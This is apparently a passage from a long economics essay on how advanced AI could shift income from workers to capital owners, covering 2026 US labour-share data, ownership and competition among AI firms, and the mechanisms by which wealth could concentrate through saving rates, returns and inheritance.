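As machines multiplied, limited land, energy and raw materials would become scarcer, and returns on machines would fall. Workers would not necessarily benefit, since the income that machine owners lost could go to whoever owned the land or the mines, as it did to landowners beside American railways. Trammell and Patel put the natural resource share of world income at about 5% today. They expect it to stay low for a long time, but perhaps approach 100% if people eventually cover the planet with solar panels and robot factories.

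Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reached much the same conclusion as Albrecht, who calls the outcome with no labour income a "knife-edge". In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Krier also says that forecasts of this kind rest on many assumptions, any one of which could change the result, and that people forget how fragile the combination is. Krier finds such forecasts useful for seeing what might happen, but rarely a sufficient basis for decisive action now.

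That is good advice about how confident to be, but it applies equally to forecasts in which workers keep a comfortable share. "Knife-edge" seems too strong. A knife-edge outcome disappears if any number changes slightly, but when σ is 2, the formula gives the same result for any required return below 11%, and that range widens as machines improve. The outcome does require that nothing interrupt the process for a very long time.

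Albrecht also considers a world in which machines and workers are perfectly interchangeable, so that σ is infinite, and concludes that labour would become worthless. But under the formula, a 16-fold rise in capital would take the capital share to 89% and leave the wage unchanged. Workers would produce as much as before but would no longer benefit from anyone else's investment.

### Wages after AGI

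In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models growth and work after AGI, assuming that computing power can perform all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must do more of to keep growing, from accessory work, which it can do without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. Humans may keep some of the accessory work because using computers for it isn't worthwhile.

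From then on, growth comes from adding computing power. A worker's pay settles at the value of the computing it would take to do the same job. Suppose replacing an accountant takes computing that could otherwise produce $30,000 worth of goods a year. No employer will pay the accountant more than that, however rich the economy becomes. If a country has 100 such workers and an annual output of $6 million, their wages total $3 million, or half of output. If output grows to $300 million, their wages are still $3 million, which is now 1% of output.

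Wages in Restrepo's model therefore level off, while those in the formula with σ at 2 keep rising. The formula assumes that people always contribute something machines cannot fully replace, and that more machines make this contribution more valuable. In Restrepo's model, machines can fully replace people in every task that growth depends on. Wages stay above zero in both cases, but workers share in growth indefinitely only under the formula's assumptions.

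People may also keep some jobs because customers prefer a human. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters. In a 2022 paper on preparing for a future without work, Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs discuss "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest and judge, that society might reserve for humans even if machines could do them. If people spent a constant or growing fraction of their income on human work as they became richer, the labour share would not fall to zero.

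Trammell and Patel respond that full automation can leave some jobs to people. It requires only machine versions good enough that customers don't quickly shift their spending to the human ones as machine-made goods become plentiful. Nobody knows whether customers would behave this way. The most popular athletes and musicians earn enormous sums, but they employ few people, and many customers have been happy to replace bank clerks and travel agents with a screen.

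Labour's share of income also depends on how much owners save. Suppose everyone devotes a quarter of their spending to services that only humans provide, working without machines. If owners and workers spend everything they earn, labour receives 25% of national income. If owners instead save 80% of their income and invest it in more machines, labour receives only about 6%. Patel, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a similar point when he says he doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold up the building of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A strong taste for human company could support many jobs even if capital grows much faster than the pay for them.

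### The American labour share in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8% of what businesses outside farming produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cited the figure in a talk at Yale in November, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). News reports of the speech called it a share of national income, but the series excludes farms and government. The bureau then reported a share of 53.0% for the third quarter and again described it as the lowest on record, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

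The labour share stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s, long before the current wave of AI. Some of the fall comes from changes in how people report their income. A doctor who owns a clinic can take less salary and more profit to reduce a tax bill, which lowers the measured labour share even though the doctor does the same work for the same money. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share to such changes, according to the economist Jared Bernstein in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. Barr also acknowledged measurement problems but said a clear downward trend remained after adjusting for them.

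More recently, import tariffs have distorted the official labour share, which is workers' pay divided by the value of output. That value includes taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose output is 100, these taxes take 8 and workers get 55 of the remaining 92. If the taxes rise to 10 and workers and owners split the rest in the same proportions as before, workers get 53.8. The official labour share falls from 55% to 53.8%, although owners have gained nothing at workers' expense.

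Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, removed these taxes from the calculation in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). On his measure, the labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Prakken thinks a falling labour share would be the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents. But his figures end in the first quarter of 2026, just before the record low, and he warns that national totals could hide early effects in particular industries.

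*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, also finds little new in the recent decline. The labour share's path after the pandemic looked similar to earlier cycles, in which it usually jumped during a recession, fell during the recovery and sometimes rose again later. Pay fell relative to output within industries, so the decline did not simply reflect a shift towards industries that employ few people. One would expect this if machines were replacing workers, but also if firms had raised their profit margins.

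In the formula, adding capital always lowers the return on it, even when σ is 2 and the capital share is rising. Yet the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found that the return on capital in American companies rose after the pandemic and stayed higher, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Adding capital alone cannot explain that increase, but better technology, greater market power or weaker bargaining by workers could. The timing suggests that the shift began before firms were using generative AI on any scale. Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon told clients that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom, Fortune (2026) reported.

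Neiman is more inclined to blame AI. He argues that housing costs, tax changes and new ways of counting software and research spending cannot explain a decline that appears in many countries and inside the largest American companies. He also doubts that market power is the main cause. A company's reported profits include the return on the buildings and machines it owns, so higher profits need not mean weaker competition. He considers technological change a leading contender to explain the rapid fall over the previous five quarters. He may be right about the long trend, but his case for the recent quarters is weaker. It rests mainly on what tools like ChatGPT can visibly do, and the sharp rise in US import tariffs in 2025 could also have contributed.

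Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers after ChatGPT appeared. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews such research, describes the overall evidence as mixed. Freelance writers and translators also seem to have lost work, but other researchers question whether AI caused the declines, and studies of the whole economy find limited effects. Barr thought AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*.

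AI could also lower the labour share before it replaces many people. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. A data centre uses a vast amount of capital and employs very few people, so the same money would have created more work if spent on a factory. Krugman expects slower wage growth as a result, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. If he is right, part of this effect could fade when investment in AI slows, whereas machines that can do people's jobs would remain.

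## Who owns advanced AI in 2026, and whether competition will last

If AI shifts income from workers to owners, who gains will depend on who the owners are and whether newcomers can keep taking business from them. The AI boom has turned two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, into giants. Both depend on older giants for chips, data centres and money, and those giants own parts of them.

### Chips and data centres

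Training an advanced AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can supply them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, which dominate AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses, which rent out computers in data centres. Together they had somewhat over 60% of that market in 2025.

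American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) conclude in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are monopolies or oligopolies, meaning markets with one seller or very few. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* adds that a cloud company with its own AI models could favour them over competitors' models. The largest cloud companies all have their own models.

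| Layer | Leading companies | Notable owners |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-printing machines | ASML | Stock-market investors |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Stock-market investors; Taiwan's government has about 6% |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | Stock-market investors; Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has 3–4% |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Stock-market investors; Jeff Bezos has about 8% of Amazon |
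| Frontier AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta | Founders, staff, older technology companies, a foundation, state funds and stock-market investors |

Some founders' control of their companies far exceeds their share of the profits. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own a little over a tenth of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but have just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with only about 13% of its shares. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

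### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. Investors in the subsidiary agreed to cap their returns at a multiple of the money they put in, and any further profit would have gone to the non-profit (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). The multiple on Microsoft's first $1 billion was reportedly 100, which would have capped the return on that investment at $100 billion.

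In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Any shares OpenAI has sold since will have reduced these percentages. The foundation still appoints the company's directors. The loss of the old limits matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, because the foundation would eventually have received everything above them and now receives only its percentage.

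Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by the end of 2024, and court documents showed in 2025 that Google owned 14%. State funds from Singapore and Qatar, along with a Canadian teachers' pension plan, also bought shares in 2025. Anthropic gave the power to elect most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

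Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares on sale were only about 5% of the company, so earlier investors kept nearly all of it. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so most of the rise to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price went to those early owners before most members of the public could buy shares. A 1.5% stake was worth about $26 billion at the end of the first day of trading.

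### What the older giants gained

Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. A year later Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion.

Some of the money that older companies invest also comes back to them as sales, which Federal Reserve governor Barr calls "circular financing". By November 2026 cloud companies and chip makers had bought more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. If a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company, which then spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company gets $10 billion of revenue and a stake in a possible rival, mostly for the cost of running the computers. The AI company gets computing it might not otherwise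 have been able to afford. Barr pointed out that such deals are small for the investors but critical for the companies they fund.

An established firm that owns part of a newcomer can lose customers to it and still share its profits, whereas in Schumpeter's account of creative destruction, newcomers ruin established firms. Someone who has held shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia for the past decade has gained from the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic without having to choose between them. The list of leading companies has probably changed much more than the group of people who own them.

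A crash could also change who owns advanced AI. Barr expected the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of 2026. Their other obligations, such as long leases and guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion. *Fortune* reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing. After the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, several companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and others bought their cables cheaply. Barr is not very worried about direct losses from AI lending, because relatively little debt supports the boom so far, and he thinks the boom could also continue.

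### Which households own the shares

In the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, the richest tenth of American households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half held 2%, The Tribune reported. The top 1% alone held nearly $60 trillion, or about a third of the total, according to Asianet Newsable. Average wealth was roughly $45 million per household in the top 1% and $55,000 per household in the bottom half.

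Other Federal Reserve data show less concentration. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) put the richest tenth's share at 59% and the richest thousandth's at 15%. These figures come from accounts that also count the pensions employers have promised to pay, which probably explains part of the difference.

Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general, because many middle-class families have most of their money in their homes. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half owned 1%, according to Federal Reserve data. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of listed companies and American households owned them in these proportions, the top 1% would gain about $400,000 per household and the bottom half about $150. Foreign investors own a sizeable part of the American stock market, so the actual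 gains would be smaller but just as unequal.

Competition between AI companies would not by itself do much to change who owns them. If five companies share the market instead of one, the same households may own all five. Competition would lower shareholders' profits and the prices everyone pays, which is why economists disagree so strongly about whether it will last.

### Why a few companies could stay ahead

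Barr described two possible futures in a November speech at Yale, according to Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* ("A Federal Reserve governor called for preparation for serious disruptions," 2026). In one, competition makes AI cheap and widespread, and small businesses get skills and information they could not afford before. In the other, a few firms dominate and keep most of the returns. Barr stressed that he was not predicting either.

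The simplest reason to expect the second future is the cost of training a model, which a company pays once however many people use it. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and each task it performs costs $1. One company performing 10 billion tasks spends $15 billion in total. Two companies that each train a model and perform half of the tasks spend $20 billion between them. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several firms could, or

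C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂

and C is the cost of producing a given quantity. If the two companies in the example compete until the price falls to $1, neither recovers its $5 billion. One of them may then leave the market, and the other can raise its price.

Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, because a company that has trained a model to write code can sell the same model to translators at little extra cost. They add that if AI could do any cognitive task, the market for AI models would be the entire economy, so dominating it would matter far more than dominating a single industry such as carrot growing.

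Data can add to a leader's advantage. The paper *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A company with many customers collects data from their use of its agents and improves the agents, which attracts more customers. Large companies can also afford to run many more agents at once than smaller rivals.

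Skilled researchers have also gathered in fewer companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to follow workers who left AI jobs for other companies. The 10% of firms that hired the most of these workers took 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. An American company that had already attracted twice as many AI workers as another went on to attract about 2.07 times as many new ones. In Southeast Asia the figure was about 2.36 times. For other workers it was slightly below two.

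But the same study found that the leading firms changed often. In the United States, 72.6% of the firms at the centre of the AI hiring network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other hiring. Concentration rose while turnover stayed high, and Gomez found the same pattern among the very rich. Li and colleagues' data end in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the current contest for researchers.

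In the July speech, Barr argued that computing has always tended to favour industry leaders, but that the leaders in AI may gain an unprecedented advantage because their models help to develop the next ones. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is rough at best.

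A lead that grows in this way could be hard to see. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. Over the next year, A's better AI lets it make two years' worth of normal progress while B makes one and a half. A's lead doubles, from half a year's worth of normal progress to a full year's worth. Yet B's new model is as good as the one A had six months earlier, so B is still six months behind when the gap is measured in months.

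If one company did win the whole market, it would probably keep prices high. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a single AI producer that restricts output, which slows the spread of AI and lets the producer keep part of the gains as profit. In this model, AI and replaceable workers do the same work, so those workers' wages adjust to the price of AI. An AI monopoly could therefore protect their pay for a while, at the expense of everyone who would have benefited from cheaper AI.

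### Why rivals could keep catching up

One prediction that a single company would stay far ahead has already proved wrong. In September 2023 the first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper described a clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 AI developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Users would have preferred the top model's answer to the second-best model's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut its price per unit of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies barely covered the cost of running their models.

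Korinek and Vipra also mention that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and they conclude that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. xAI's rise is good evidence that the leaders' head start did not protect them. It is weaker evidence that newcomers without a fortune could do the same, because xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was already among the richest people in the world.

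*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this kind of competition will probably continue indefinitely, mainly because matching the best model six months after its release is much cheaper than building it first. Capability rises more slowly as a company adds more computing power, so a rival can spend far less and end up only slightly behind. Algorithms also become about six times as efficient each year, according to an estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $410 million to match after six months and $170 million after a year, even if chips became no cheaper.

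These are large savings, but $410 million is still a lot of money. Goldstein and Salib claim that followers spend only a fraction as much as leaders, citing a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model for $294,000. That figure covers only the last stage of training. DeepSeek had said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Followers can save more by using the leaders' published methods or by training on the answers that the leaders' models give, though training on those answers works only while the leaders let other people use their best models.

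Nevertheless, in 2026 the best models that anyone can download and run, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading companies' public models. If a company's advantage halves every six months, instead of shrinking by about 20% a year, Nordhaus's calculation implies that innovators keep about 0.4% of the gains from their innovations, rather than 2.2%.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users will protect the leaders. Until late 2024 companies improved their models mostly by training them on more human writing. They now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in a virtual environment and learns from the attempts that succeed. Progress depends more on how many good environments a company's engineers can build than on how many customers it has. But user data could become important again, because a company whose agents already work inside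 thousands of businesses can see which tasks matter there and where its agents fail, which should help it build better environments.

They also suggest that a little market power might be useful, because the prospect of temporary high profits gives companies a reason to innovate, as with patents. They fear that price controls would make AI worse and eventually more expensive. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act earlier, because a dominant company will be better able to resist regulation.

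So far the evidence about AI models mostly favours Goldstein and Salib. The Tribune reported that Barr said at Yale that "vigorous competition" had kept access to AI fairly broad, and that small businesses could do much of what they need with less advanced models. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, also finds that nobody has demonstrated lasting market power or serious harm to competition after several years of investigations.

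But Goldstein and Salib deliberately consider only the market for general-purpose models. They leave out chips and cloud computing, and acknowledge that this excludes the effects of one company owning several layers. Sharp and colleagues point out that once a model is freely available, computing power and engineering skill become the main constraints, and richer users have more of both. Competition between models could then lower their prices while the owners of scarce chips and data centres take much of the gain, as the owner of the town's only fast stream did in the power-loom example.

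*Fortune* reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. But Google's own chips now compete with Nvidia's, and Goldstein and Salib cite Google as an example of a large company that made a market more competitive by expanding into another layer of the industry.

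### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful measure would be the gap in capability between the leading models and their cheapest rivals at the same moment. If that gap grows for several years, even though followers remain about six months behind, AI is probably helping the leaders to pull away. If it stays small after AI does most of the leaders' research, Barr's worry about an unprecedented advantage would look much weaker. Comparing public models may not be enough, because the leading companies already have stronger models they have not released. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be far ahead without outsiders knowing.

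Profits would provide a second test. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenues, very thin profit margins and no monopoly power, and reduce inequality overall. Anthropic's shareholders seem to expect higher profits. To be worth $1.75 trillion at twenty times its annual profit, a company would have to earn $87.5 billion a year. With a 5% margin, that would take $1.75 trillion of annual revenue, about 26 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Either AI sales will become vast, or margins will be much higher than Goldstein and Salib expect, or the shares are overpriced. Margins that stayed high for years, after counting the cost of training new models, would be strong evidence of market power, but a few months of high margins after each release would not.

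Who enters the market would also be useful evidence. A new company that reached the frontier without money from a cloud company, a government or a billionaire would support Goldstein and Salib. If the only successful entrants were subsidiaries of large, established companies, the number of competitors could rise without adding any new owners.

Finally, it matters how long the suppliers' advantage lasts. If new chip designers and data centres lower the price of computing, most of the benefit of cheap AI should reach its users. If Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies keep high margins while models become almost free, Goldstein and Salib will have been right about models, and Narechania and Sitaraman about the rest of the industry.

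## How ownership could narrow and stop changing hands

Even if competition keeps AI companies' profits low, some people will own far more capital than others. Today wages reduce the effect of this inequality, because people who own no shares can still earn money and save some of it. If nearly all income came from capital, a household could add to its wealth only by saving some of the income from that wealth.

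Trammell and Patel consider a case in which, after full automation, everyone pays the same tax rate, suffers no sudden losses, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. Inequality would then level off at a very high level, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. But they expect it to keep rising, because the rich tend to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns.

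### How small differences compound

In an economy without wages,

growth of a household's wealth = fraction of income saved × return.

At a return of 5%, a household that saves 80% of its income grows 4% richer each year, and one that saves 40% grows 2% richer. A group that starts with 1% of all wealth faces a population with 99 times as much, so it reaches half of the total once its wealth has grown 99 times as much as everyone else's. If its wealth grows at a rate g and other people's at a rate h, that takes

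years = ln 99 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h)).

| The group | Everyone else | Years until the group owns half |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 6%, saves all of it | Earn 5%, save all of it | 485 |
| Earns 25%, saves all of it | Earn 20%, save all of it | 113 |
| Earns 5%, saves 80% of it | Earn 5%, save 40% of it | 237 |
| Earns 20%, saves 80% of it | Earn 20%, save 40% of it | 64 |

Saving habits are the same in the last two rows, but the higher return cuts the time by almost three-quarters. Fast growth would therefore narrow ownership faster even if nobody's behaviour changed. At today's returns the process takes 485 years, which is so long that something has always interrupted it.

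There is good evidence that returns on wealth differ between people. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used 12 years of Norwegian tax records covering the whole population. Average returns on net worth varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.1%, and differed even among people who held the same narrow type of asset. Richer people earned higher returns. The gaps persisted over time, and parents with high returns tended to have children with high returns. Some of the gap at the bottom probably comes from the interest that people with little wealth pay on their debts, so the figures overstate how badly a small saver would do in an ordinary fund.

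*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which some households earn higher returns than others. Returns varied by about five percentage points, and lucky or skilled households kept about 92% of their advantage from one year to the next. With little redistribution, the top 1% ended up with about 24% of the wealth. The distribution of wealth depended more on how widely returns varied than on how hard people tried to avoid a wealth tax. The model replaces households that die with poorer newcomers, so it does not show what happens when parents leave fortunes to their children.

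### Companies that small savers cannot buy

The rich can earn more partly because some of the best investments are closed to everyone else. Small new firms that grow very quickly account for much of the economy's growth, and they are usually private while they grow, so founders, early employees and large investors get most of the gain. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when they wrote. They attribute the rise mainly to companies whose value lies in secret technology. Outsiders can't easily judge what such a company is worth, and the company would lose some of its advantage by revealing the technology to them.

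Most poorer households also own the wrong kind of capital. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, usually a partly owned house. A house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Its value comes mostly from the building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture, which might be useful for solar panels.

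Companies currently have some reason to court small savers, because millions of pensions add up to a great deal of money, but that reason could weaken. In Edhan and Hellman (2026), *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, "breakaway" is the point at which savings from machine and AI income cover all the investment needed for further automation. Suppose a country earns 100 and has to invest 21. Owners receive 40 and save 30% of it, while workers receive 60 and save 15%, so owners supply 12 and workers 9. If owners' income rises to 70, they can supply all 21 themselves. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even if it lowers total output, as long as it moves enough income to people who save more.

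Nothing in their model stops workers from buying shares after breakaway. But Trammell and Patel point out that companies accept the cost of listing on a stock exchange to reach more investors. If a few people held nearly all the wealth, most companies would have little reason to list.

Trammell sounded more hopeful about this in June 2026, when he and the economist Alex Imas spoke to Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He said that well under 20% of the value of American companies, leaving out tiny ones, is private. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares soon, and he thought AI itself might make listing paperwork cheaper. Anthropic did go public that November, the Associated Press reported, but most of the rise in its value had already gone to its earlier owners. Small savers may therefore eventually be able to invest in nearly everything but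 still miss the years of fastest growth.

### Higher returns on existing wealth

Automation might also increase the return on wealth in general. In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019), *Uneven Growth*, automation increases the demand for capital, and people have to be offered a higher return before they will accumulate that much more of it. In the long run,

return on wealth = discount rate + p × γ × n.

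The discount rate is the reward people want for saving instead of spending. p is the yearly chance of dying, γ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over their lives, and n is capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is 2% and γ is 2, increasing n from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the return by 1.2 percentage points.

People who live long enough then build up larger fortunes. Among people with the same wage, incomes follow Pareto's formula, and 1/α is exactly equal to n. The richest 1% of them therefore receive a share of

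0.01^(1 − n).

The top 1% of the group receives about 4% of its income when n is 0.3, 16% when it is 0.6 and 63% when it is 0.9. The actual top 1% in the United States receives far more than 4%, partly because wages differ and partly because the model leaves out inheritance and unequal returns. People in the model start with nothing and spend everything they have before dying, so automation makes wealth much more concentrated without creating dynasties.

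Caballero (2026) reaches a different result about returns in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*. In his model, AI moves income to people who save a lot, and their extra saving gradually lowers the interest rate. If the economy ends up with much more capital, wages are higher and the real interest rate is lower. Which model is closer to the truth depends largely on whether rich people need higher returns to save more or would do so anyway. Lower returns would slow the compounding in the table, but people who save more would still pull ahead of those who save less.

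### When AI systems found the companies

Today, as Schumpeter described, new companies keep creating fortunes that overtake older ones. Atkeson and Irie (2020) tried to measure how much this matters in *Understanding 100 Years of the Evolution of Top Wealth Shares*. In their model, most families hold a mix of investments whose value rises and falls fairly gently. A small minority have nearly all their wealth in one company, whose value swings about as much as a single listed stock. Families occasionally found a company, and those who own one occasionally sell it and spread the money across other investments.

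This simple model reproduces the fall and later rise in the share of American wealth held by the very rich over the past century. It also roughly matches turnover on the Forbes 400. In the model, a family that began at the bottom is almost as likely as any other to be at the very top after 50 to 70 years. This is more mobility than most studies of real families find, partly because the model ignores differences in wages and schooling.

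In Atkeson and Irie's model, risky family companies produce both concentration and turnover. When families sell their companies sooner, the share of wealth at the top falls dramatically. An economy without human founders might therefore lose one source of inequality along with its main source of new rich people. If everyone then earned the same return and saved the same amount, each person's share of wealth would stay the same. If returns or saving were unequal, wealth would keep concentrating, with no new founders to interrupt it.

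Trammell and Patel think this will happen once entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people can own and leave to their children. Even if cheap AI let anyone start a company, the rich would have an advantage because they could fund many more attempts. Suppose it costs $1 million to set up an AI founder, and one in fifty builds a company worth $100 million while the others fail. Someone with exactly $1 million has a 2% chance of getting rich and a 98% chance of losing everything. Someone with $1 billion can fund a thousand attempts, expect about twenty successes and finish with about $2 billion. Talent and determination, which some poor people have today, would no longer make up for the difference in money.

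### Inheritance without wages

Most people now save from their wages and spend much of those savings in retirement, and the next generation does the same. Without wages, the young would have nothing to save until someone gave them money. A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and what fraction of it they passed on. Schooling, family connections and ability, which helped the grandchildren of Chinese landlords and American slaveholders recover, would matter much less.

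Trammell and Patel therefore think a family that spends its fortune could almost never get it back. If everyone's wealth grows 20% a year and one family spends half of what it has, that family will be half as rich as it would have been, however long the boom lasts.

Families who foresee this would have good reason to limit their heirs' spending, and Trammell and Patel expect more of them to set up trusts that keep heirs from spending the principal. Older legal devices did much the same for landed estates until most Western countries abolished them over the past two centuries. Charitable foundations could grow too. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that spends only the minimum grows by about 1% a year if it earns 6%, but would grow by about 20% if it earned 25%.

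John D. Rockefeller's heirs have far less than they would if the family fortune had kept up with the economy. By the usual estimate, the fortune was worth about 1.5% of American output when he died in 1937, and the same fraction today would be a little under $500 billion for the whole family. Patel suggests the heirs would be trillionaires, which is probably an exaggeration. He argues that nobody could buy the whole economy before index funds existed, so an heir who missed a few very successful industries fell behind.

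### Who would inherit, and the Kelly rule

Trammell and Patel conclude that, without strong redistribution, the future would belong to people who

- start out richest,
- are most patient, or at least save as if they were,
- invest in the way closest to the Kelly rule, and
- are most willing and able to commit themselves and their heirs to all this.

The Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, tells an investor how much to risk on a favourable bet that comes up again and again. If the chance of winning is w, and each dollar staked wins b dollars, the fraction of one's wealth to stake is

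f = w − (1 − w) / b.

If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and pays even money (b = 1), the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth on each toss. After a hundred tosses with the expected sixty heads, a gambler who does this has about 7.5 times the starting amount. One who stakes 10% has 4.5 times the starting amount. One who stakes 40% has lost about a fifth of it, despite the favourable odds, because a 40% loss takes a 67% gain to undo. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest average result, but the gambler loses all of it on the first tail.

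The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which amounts to maximising its long-run growth rate. Many people would accept slower growth in exchange for smaller swings in their wealth, so the rule is not the best policy for everyone. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and some people roughly follow the rule, the probability that those people own almost everything approaches 100% over time. This can take a very long time. If the gamblers who stake 20% begin with 1% of the money and everyone else stakes 10%, the 20% group typically needs about 900 tosses to own half.

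The formula also explains why the earlier example of the AI founders favours the rich. With w at 0.02 and b at 99, the formula gives a stake of about 1% of one's wealth. Since one attempt costs $1 million, only people with around $99 million or more should make even one attempt under this rule. Trammell and Patel accept that anyone who is not already rich has to risk far more than this to have a chance of catching up, and will probably go bust.

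Imas doubts that patience works this way. He told Patel that people usually want wealth for comfort or status, and that great industrialists have tended to spend theirs eventually, often on things like libraries. Trammell replied that a few exceptions are enough to concentrate wealth. Some people already seem never to tire of accumulating, and they haven't come to own most wealth because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. If trusts or very long lives prevented those losses, these people would save the most and eventually own the most. Imas granted that his argument barely applies to a world with so few owners. Trammell's reply is strong, but it depends on exceptional savers controlling their money for centuries, which nobody has yet managed.

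### Could AI advice equalise returns?

If everyone could consult an excellent AI adviser, the gap in returns would probably narrow but not close. Fagereng and colleagues think the persistent differences in Norway partly reflect financial knowledge and entrepreneurial talent, which AI could supply to everyone. But the differences also reflect how much risk people take and how much they have to invest, and advice does not change the size of anyone's savings.

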